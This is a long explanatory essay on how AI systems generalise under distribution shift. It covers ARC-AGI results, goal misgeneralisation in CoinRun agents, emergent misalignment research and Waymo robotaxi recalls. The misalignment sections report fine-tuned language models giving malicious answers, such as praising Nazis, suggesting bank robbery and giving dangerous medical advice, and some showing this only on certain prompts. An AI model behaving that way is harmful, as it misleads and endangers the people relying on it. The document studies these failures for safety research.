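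Anyone can study the public games, so a harness could suit them unusually well. Even so, the July score of 7.8% clearly understated what the model could do in an unfamiliar game. A person who had to play from notes, with no other memory of earlier turns, might also do badly. Chollet told The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that it is acceptable for companies to use different settings if they report the settings and cost clearly.

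*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) warns of some risk that the tasks used to test commercial models could leak, because testing sends them to the companies' servers. A separate set of ARC-AGI-2 tasks is fully private, and only systems that run offline can be tested on it. Faisal reports that the best score on that set rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Leaked answers therefore can't explain the progress on ARC-AGI-2. Developers can still train models on similar puzzles and games, which makes the format familiar even when each task is new.

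### Proofs that were in no training set

Nobody knows the answer to an open mathematical problem, so it can't be in a model's training data. In 2026, AI solved several such problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude in November, and computers have checked every step of the proof. Models that could only repeat or lightly edit what they had read could not have produced these results.

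However, a new theorem is still partly familiar. Models are trained on many proofs, and a new proof can combine known techniques in a new way, much as the weather models drew on other storms to predict the one in Dubai. Mathematical problems are also stated precisely, and the rules don't change between training and use. A new proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can find answers far beyond its training data, but weaker evidence of how it will perform when the rules are unknown or the information is incomplete. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on games with unknown rules, though ARC Prize notes that the games are tightly limited in scope, with fixed goals and predictable mechanics.

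### How far does checking explain the difference?

It may seem odd that models can prove famous conjectures and still miscount coffee mugs. One explanation is that a mathematician can let a model make many attempts and have a computer reject the wrong ones. If each attempt is right with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

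| Chance that one attempt is right | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.00001% | 0.001% |

When a perfect checker is available, a model needs only one right answer among many attempts. A model that is wrong 99% of the time can therefore be very useful in mathematics but useless for a task where someone has to act on its first answer. Checking each step helps even more with long arguments. If a proof has 200 steps and each is right 99% of the time, the whole proof is right only 13% of the time. If a checker catches each mistake and the model gets up to three tries at each step, the whole proof is right more than 99.9% of the time.

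The results on Humanity's First Exam partly fit this explanation. The best models reached 100% when they needed to succeed only once in several tries, so a perfect checker would have removed their remaining errors. But automatically checking how many mugs are steaming would require another system that can see them. Taking the most common of several answers helps only if the model's mistakes vary, so it would not have helped the model that was 97% confident in the wrong move on the 15 puzzle.

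The best ARC-AGI systems also check their work. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which several copies of an open model write and test programs to solve each grid puzzle. In the games, the copies test guesses about the rules a few actions at a time and record in files which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3 without training on the test games. These checks are weaker than those in mathematics because the tasks are underspecified, so a system can pass every check and still choose the wrong rule.

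Checking leaves at least two things unexplained. The first is where the good attempts come from. If each attempt has a one-in-a-billion chance of success, even 10,000 attempts are almost certain to all fail (bottom row of the table), and a long proof put together at random would have a far smaller chance. Claude must have proposed useful ideas much more often than chance would allow. GPT-6 Astra cannot have found the rules of the games by blind trial and error either, since it needed fewer actions than most people.

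The second is why so many of the errors involve vision. The models also had no outside checker for the text questions on Humanity's First Exam, but they got most of them right. Errors are harder to remove without checking, but the models also seem to have a separate weakness in getting information from pictures.

### Growing coverage or a lasting limit?

Some of this evidence suggests that larger training sets and longer reasoning will make most unfamiliar situations manageable. On this view, most new problems have some familiar parts, and a model that has learned enough general methods can break a problem into steps it knows, then test and correct its guesses. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes on the objects and rules in a compact notation it had invented, then used the notation to plan its moves. People also approach new games by comparing them with ones they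 know, so relying on familiar parts doesn't necessarily show shallow understanding.

The speed of progress also supports this view. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more actions than people even after it could finish the games, but this proved wrong within six months. In July, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* whether the low scores on ARC-AGI-3 would turn out to be a "fleeting artifact" once models had better memory, and for the best models they largely did.

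The case for a lasting limit rests on the pattern of failures. A person who can solve a scrambled 15 puzzle can also solve one that is a single move from the end, because both take the same understanding. Bhatia's model could solve only the scrambled one, because its ability depended on what was in its training data. *ARC Prize 2025* similarly argued that the reasoning of leading models was "constrained to knowledge coverage". If that is still true, more data and practice will leave gaps in rarer situations, and users will keep finding new failures as developers fix the ones that benchmarks expose. As this view would predict, smaller models scored low on ARC-AGI-3 after scoring high on ARC-AGI-2.

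The evidence from 2026 counts against the strongest version of this argument, in which models can do nothing that their training data don't already contain. It is harder to rule out a weaker version, in which large models can solve many new problems but still have blind spots that nobody can predict from their successes. The visual errors are consistent with this weaker version, but they could also be a temporary weakness in one skill.

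A new kind of test is most informative when it first appears, before developers can train models for it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as new combinations of old ones. If the best models do well on it immediately, with a harness that preserves their reasoning, that would be good evidence that their abilities carry over to unfamiliar problems. Scores near zero, followed by rapid improvement within a few months, would suggest that the models still depend on practice with each new kind of task.

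## When does a system stay competent but do the wrong thing?

Suppose a delivery robot has learned its job in a building where the post room is at the end of the corridor, and is then moved to one where the post room is beside the entrance. The robot might lose a skill and get stuck on a doorstep. Or it might keep its skills and cross the building without trouble, but pursue the wrong goal by leaving every parcel at the end of the corridor.

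Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this second kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent still acts capably in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. This can happen even when the reward is faultless. The robot's developer rightly rewarded deliveries to the post room, but in the old building, going to the end of the corridor earned exactly the same reward.

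A capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than one that gets stuck, and improving its skills may increase the damage. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using learned models of how the world works and what is rewarded. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model only helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

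### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game, to test how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward comes from a coin at the far right, beyond obstacles and monsters. A computer can generate as many new levels as needed.

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, and the agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the coin was in a random place in each test level, the agents generally ignored it, but they still dodged the monsters, jumped the obstacles and reached the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, which is another case of underspecification.

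An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it sometimes, so its score can be mistaken for partial success. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, and their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%, and the trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

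Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in some levels, which made "get the coin" a better rule than "go right". With random placement in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and higher percentages helped further.

### Following the wrong guide

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each round. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, it often had a partner that already knew the order, and it learned to follow this partner and remember the route.

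The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order. The agent followed it and collected repeated penalties, even though its own past reward was part of its input. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This shift made the agent lose its skills, but it still did better than when it used them to follow the wrong partner.

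Nobody had set up the training to produce this result, whereas the CoinRun researchers deliberately kept the coin in one place. But Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their other examples to show the failure, so their collection isn't evidence of how common it is.

### Does the agent really have a goal?

One objection is that describing an agent as having a "goal" reads too much into its behaviour. An agent that runs to the right may have only learned to press one button, without anything inside it that resembles an aim.

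The definitions make no claims about inner desires. Shah and colleagues consider behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing some task well. They also require that the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little extra training. Otherwise, they count the failure as a lack of ability.

Langosco and colleagues made the idea more exact by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the path as an attempt to reach some destination, and the other as a set of fixed reactions to whatever is in front of the agent. They average the probability of the path over many possible destinations, then over many possible sets of reactions. If the agent earns little reward and

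P(path | some destination) > P(path | fixed reactions)

they call it goal misgeneralisation. They tried this on paths in a small grid, which they had generated to represent different kinds of behaviour. The table gives −log P, so a lower number means a better explanation:

| Behaviour when the goal or start moves | Some destination | Fixed reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal's new position | 10.5 | 30.5 |
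| Goes to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 |
| Moves at random until it meets a memorised route | 72 | 69 |

The test separates a misdirected agent from a lost one, but the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

Researchers can also test a description of a goal by checking its predictions. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of simply going right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, as expected if it was going right rather than heading for the wall.

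The same experiment also partly supports the objection. Part of the agent learns to estimate future reward, and training uses these value estimates to improve the policy. The estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. Yet the policy took the agent through the wall. "Go right" describes the agent's behaviour well, but it would be a mistake to assume the network contains a single aim.

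### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models can over-generalise in a related way, by applying what they learned in one narrow task to unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without any warning about it. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

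According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear in controls trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Training on code, even flawed code, was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seemed to matter that the assistant was giving bad code to someone who had not asked for it.

The rate of bad answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

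In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight kinds of wrong advice, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they wrote 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on the correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice gave suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared in reasoning models that received no examples of bad answers, only a higher reward for giving them.

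Unlike the CoinRun agent, whose training rewarded only good behaviour, these models learned bad behaviour from their training, and it spread surprisingly far.

### Harmless data, odd results

Narrow training data can change a model's behavior broadly even when the data is harmless. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds, using 208 now-disused names from an 1838 book. The model began to answer other questions as if it were living in the 19th century. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found only a weak effect when they trained two small open models on the old names alone, with at most 10% of answers sounding old-fashioned.

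Other researchers have trained models on a dataset of answers expressing unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. No single answer in the dataset would alarm someone checking it, but when Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used it in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the trained models also gave some misaligned answers.

### A villain or a neighbourhood?

Wang and colleagues attribute the spread to what the model learned before fine-tuning. A language model trained on the web learns to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A malicious character would give bad car advice, so strengthening that character lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data. This also strengthens the character's other habits.

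To test this, they split GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features and looked for ones that became more active after the harmful training. In ordinary text, the most influential of these responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's activity made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and raised misalignment to as much as 62% by strengthening a single one. They also searched a million web documents for the features' likely origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

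Li and colleagues dispute that the model switches to an evil character. They took 822 questions that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and, before fine-tuning, measured how close each one was to the training data in the model's internal activity. After fine-tuning, the model gave its most harmful answers to the questions closest to that data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The trend did not appear when they instead instructed a model to play an evil character. Format also mattered. Rewriting advice as computer code with the same content was among the changes that cut misalignment by about half on average.

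Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activity before fine-tuning predicts which questions will get misaligned answers, so the spread has a pattern.

The two accounts may be partly compatible. The experiments that add and subtract features show that character-like features can cause bad answers, and distance may determine how strongly a question activates them. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers some support for combining the accounts. In its experiments, a model learned new behaviour while playing a role, and the behaviour spread further if the role had first been made more like the model's usual manner. But a single, universal "evil" feature looks unlikely. When Li and colleagues extracted a direction of activity linked to misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical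 advice, the copy's misalignment increased.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked how much bad behaviour spreads instead of why. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice about one subject and measured unsafe answers on others. On the stretched scale that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy, the two rates fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on another subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

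For example, if α = −0.8 and β = 0.6 (invented values), a model that gives unsafe answers to 10%, 50% or 90% of questions on the training subject would give them to about 6%, 21% or 49% of questions on the other subject. Roughly the same line fit different models for a given pair of subjects. Predictions for a model left out of the calculation were less exact and explained a median of 67% of the variation in its unsafe answers.

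Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so the behaviour spread less only if the model learned it less well. Updating only the last few layers made the line flatter. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code had learned 93% of the task, on average, before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. With bad medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of the learning, which roughly fits the line. Medical advice is also closer to the safety and harm questions they used as a test.

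### Which models are affected?

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Both were among the largest. Three others became misaligned in one run, and the other seven in neither. After training on bad medical advice, all 12 gave worse answers.

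Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight open models, including newer ones, on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, their score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

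A rise from 10% to 55% scores 0.5, because the behaviour has covered half the distance to its maximum. The average scores of four of the models were:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

They also trained each model on good answers to the questions in 12 of the datasets, and misalignment hardly rose. The two newest models, in the bottom rows, were the least affected. Better training could be the reason, but Qwen3.8-27B also has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left parts of most of its layers unchanged. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much it was affected, but all their models were smaller than the two that failed consistently for Schreiber and Goldstein.

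Most of these models stayed competent. Six of the eight lost less than two percentage points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points, so some of its high score may reflect lost ability. All eight also gave confused answers more often than before, and the researchers excluded those answers from the scores.

### Low rates and particular prompts

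The famous examples arguably exaggerate the effect. Training on insecure code barely changes most open models, and 6% is less striking than 20%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the results are highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as answer length.

A low rate of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions can also understate how much a model's behaviour has changed. In tests by Domingues and colleagues, models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions, but their score for discrimination rose by 0.18. Models with identical rates on the standard questions often differed greatly in which behaviours had changed.

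Li and colleagues' account also predicts that misalignment depends on the prompt. This dependence weakens the claim that the model has become malicious in general, but it makes the problem harder to find. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes. Of these, 20% were harmful, and all the harmful ones were for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, so a developer who tested it only on those would have passed it. But when someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

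### Does a little varied data remove the problem?

Slightly varying the coin's position during training nearly solved the problem in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find it anywhere. But the researchers already knew to vary the coin's position, and a little variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they spread the cheese over a wider area, the agent still relied on location until that area was quite large.

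The first results for emergent misalignment were just as encouraging. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had made misaligned, using about 120 examples of secure code, and its misaligned answers almost disappeared. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, although the advice was unrelated to the original training.

Later tests found that the misalignment could remain after training on good data. Dubiński and colleagues gave models as many as 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation after the insecure code. The models did well on the standard questions but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the code they had trained on. Mixing the good and bad data from the start gave a similar result. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the ordinary questions, but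 to 22.3% of those that shared the format of the code. *An Emergent Mirage* also found a near-instant cure at first, but traced most of the effect to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

Clarke and colleagues found that adding harmless examples sometimes strengthens an unwanted association, because the contrast helps the model learn when the behaviour applies.

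## How have robotaxis handled situations they were not prepared for?

Robotaxis are driverless taxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs several thousand in American cities. Its cars combine trained neural networks with hand-written rules, so a driving mistake can come from something the system learned, from a rule, or from a poor fit between the two.

American manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The process is called a recall even when the cars stay in service and the company only changes their software or restricts where they drive, as Waymo has done. Since late 2025, Waymo has filed recalls over school buses, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

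### Passing stopped school buses

Drivers may usually pass a bus that has stopped for passengers. But when a school bus flashes its red lights and swings out its stop arm, they must stop and stay stopped. On many roads, this applies to oncoming drivers too.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

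Waymo explained the cause in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed on 10 December 2025, which covers 3,067 vehicles. The software includes features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

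Developers often train this kind of predictor on recorded driving, but the filing doesn't specify whether the new method was a trained network or whether the features for priority vehicles were written rules, so it doesn't show that learning was at fault. It does describe something close to a distribution shift inside the car. The streets and buses hadn't changed, but one part of the software had begun to receive different predictions from another, and its old response no longer suited them.

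Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated every affected vehicle so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and knew of no collisions.

### Violations after the update

By 20 November, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing the buses 19 times since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 times a week. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, the district's lawyers wrote that five of the violations came after Waymo had assured them on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the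 road.

Some of the cars in those five cases may not have received the update yet, so the cases don't prove that it failed. The district nevertheless demanded that Waymo stop operating during school travel hours until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. When Waymo announced the recall in December, it said that it considered the software fixes sufficient and would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

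By mid-January 2026, Austin's total had reached 24 violations, five more than eight weeks earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Perhaps five of those eight weeks were school weeks, given Thanksgiving and the winter holiday, and the old pace would have produced seven or eight violations in that time. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the Austin figures alone can't show whether the update reduced violations.

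One of the new cases had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reconstructs the case from video. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car sent a Waymo remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

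The software stopped and requested human help, which is roughly what an uncertain system should do, but the person gave the wrong answer. A better-trained network might have recognised the signals without help, but the network did not act on a confident mistake. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined the probable cause. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus.

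### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether a recall had fixed their school bus safety violations. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished the recall update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

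The total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, but almost a year passed between the update and the query, so most incidents could have come after the update even if they had become less frequent. However, Austin already knew of 16 of its 24 violations by 18 November. If NHTSA counted all of these, its majority must include many cases from other places or later months.

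Waymo told reporters that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. At Austin's earlier rate, there would be about 15 violations in ten school weeks, so the lack of citations would be good evidence of improvement if the cameras and police were working as before. It would also be compatible with NHTSA's finding, since most of the later incidents could have happened between November and March. In that case, the November update was not enough, and a later change by Waymo worked better.

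There may also have been more violations than citations. The safety researcher Phil Koopman argued in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the known cases were probably "the tip of an iceberg", because many school districts have no cameras on their buses to record other violations.

A fix for one cause can leave other causes in place, as has also happened with game-playing programs. The November update changed which of two aims took priority. It could not help a car that failed to recognise the bus's signals, or one that received a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The public documents don't show how many of the later incidents had each cause. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo for the cause of every incident and the role of remote assistance.

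### Closed freeway lanes

Construction can close a ramp or lane that was open the day before, with only a sign or a row of cones to mark the change. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures including better awareness of closures.

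On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The company restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 17 June, it filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles, before the remedy had reached the whole fleet (Waymo, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. A failure of recognition could well be a failure of learning, since driving software typically uses trained networks to recognise objects and scenes. Wrong priorities could come from a written rule, a learned one or a mixture. The filing doesn't specify which explanation applies to each of the 13 events, except to note that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs.

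In the amended filing of 2 July, Waymo described an update that helps the car recognize construction zones, ranks them above other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is useful even if the car fails to recognize the zone at the entrance, because it gets another chance to respond. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and gave remote assistants more ways to help. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

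The school-bus recall covered about eleven weeks of software, so Waymo could trace the fault to a particular change. The construction recall covers vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so that weakness may have existed for years before enough cars met the conditions that exposed it.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be impossible to cross and slowed down, but drove in anyway. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described this as a defect in 3,791 vehicles that occurs on higher-speed roads, and noted that driving into deep water can lead to a loss of control.

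Waymo left the form's cause field blank. According to the description, the car had detected the danger, so the failure was in its response rather than in mistaking a flooded road for a dry one. Choosing a safe response can be harder on a fast road, where stopping is also risky.

Waymo's first remedy, introduced on the day of the incident, was to use weather controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This protects passengers but doesn't make the software any better at handling floods, and it works only for floods that the company can anticipate. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy.

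### Safer on average, with the same mistake repeated

These failures do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, 91% fewer that cause serious injury, and 92% fewer involving pedestrians. These comparisons are fair only if the human drivers faced similar roads and traffic, and Waymo has an interest in the result. But the differences are large, and nothing in the recall filings contradicts them.

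A fleet can have a low crash rate and still handle one situation badly, because the overall rate gives each situation only as much weight as the crashes it causes. Here are some invented figures for injury crashes per million miles:

| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Near stopped school buses | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| All other driving | 4.000 | 0.800 |
| Total | 4.001 | 0.810 |

Near school buses, these robotaxis are ten times as dangerous as human drivers, yet they have 80% fewer injury crashes overall. Making them perfectly safe near school buses would reduce their total injury crashes by only about 1%. Similarly, the weather models' average scores for the whole planet hid their failure on the strongest cyclones.

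Even if cars illegally pass school buses with their stop arms out dozens of times, the crash rate doesn't change unless a pass leads to a crash. The rate does include a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and, by Waymo's account, suffered minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

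To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers at stopped school buses, researchers would need the number of violations per stopped bus. If the cars in Austin met 300 stopped buses a week, 1.5 violations a week would be one in 200, but if they met 3,000, it would be one in 2,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in December 2025. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally, but the filing doesn't include the figures. Five other vehicles passed the bus on 12 January, so the human rate isn't zero.

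A fleet's mistakes can also be more concentrated than those of human drivers. If 1% of human drivers misread any given lane closure, their mistakes are spread over many closures. If every car in a fleet instead misreads the same 1% of closures, the average error rate is the same, but construction workers at those closures would face one robotaxi after another. The Bay Area incidents, with seven cars on one day, look more like this second pattern, although the filing doesn't show how many of the cars entered at the same place.

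The school district's police found that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning", an official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). A robotaxi's behavior changes when engineers find the cause of a mistake and release new software. Engineers have few examples to work from when the situation is rare. Once they have a fix, however, they can install it in the whole fleet within days or weeks, whereas a ticket teaches only one driver. If the fix addresses the right cause, no car has to make the mistake again.

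## What makes models hold up better under shift?

Researchers have looked for training methods that make a model less likely to fail after a shift. Each method relies on extra knowledge, such as what the new inputs look like, which groups of examples might become more common, or how the data differ between hospitals. Several work well when that knowledge is available and correct, but in fair comparisons across many datasets, most have done little better than ordinary training.

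### Weighting the old examples

Importance weighting, the method that Shimodaira analysed for surveys, is meant for covariate shift. The developer needs inputs from the new setting but no labels. Each old example gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

where p(x) is how often the input x occurs in the old setting and q(x) is how often it occurs in the new one. Since p(x) × w(x) = q(x), the weighted loss on old data equals, on average, the loss in the new setting.

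The new inputs must overlap the old ones, and even then the weights can become very uneven. Suppose one in 1,000 patients at the old hospital is a child, but half the patients at the new hospital are children. Each child's record then gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.001, or 500, and each adult's gets about 0.5. Among 10,000 old records, about ten children carry half the total weight, and one mislabelled child counts as much as 1,000 mislabelled adults. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) warns that a model trained this way can depend too heavily on a few examples, or even on one.

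Statisticians measure the damage by the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In this example it is about 40, so the 10,000 records give an estimate roughly as unstable as one from 40 equally weighted records.

The weights may have no upper limit. In *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the example of old inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and new inputs with density −ln(x), for which the weight grows without bound as x approaches 0. To address this, they compare the new inputs with a mixture of old and new ones. With an even mixture, this ratio can't exceed 2, which makes it easier to estimate. They then cap the ratio and convert it back into an ordinary weight. The cap introduces some bias but makes the result more stable.

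Importance weights can also lose their effect as a large neural network trains. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while counting one class up to 256 times as much as the other. This changed how many images the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but the effect had almost vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. Importance weights influence which training errors a model makes when it can't avoid them all, but these networks could get every training image right. A penalty on large network weights restored part of the effect, but developers have no clear rule for matching the strength of that penalty to the importance weights.

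### Protecting the worst group

If a developer knows which shortcut to worry about, group-robust training can target it directly. The developer divides the training examples into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and training then lowers the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss:

minimise the largest of (average loss on group 1, …, average loss on group m)

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

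| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, long training | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group-robust, long training | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group-robust, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

After long training, networks trained with the ordinary and group-robust methods both classified every training image correctly, so the loss was close to zero in every group and no group stood out as the worst. On a dataset of faces, group-robust training then had no benefit, and both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group, blond men. Stopping early prevented the networks from fitting every image, so training had to fit some groups at the expense of others. With early stopping, ordinary training fit the smallest group poorly, while group-robust training fit it better and reached 88.3% on the worst group of faces.

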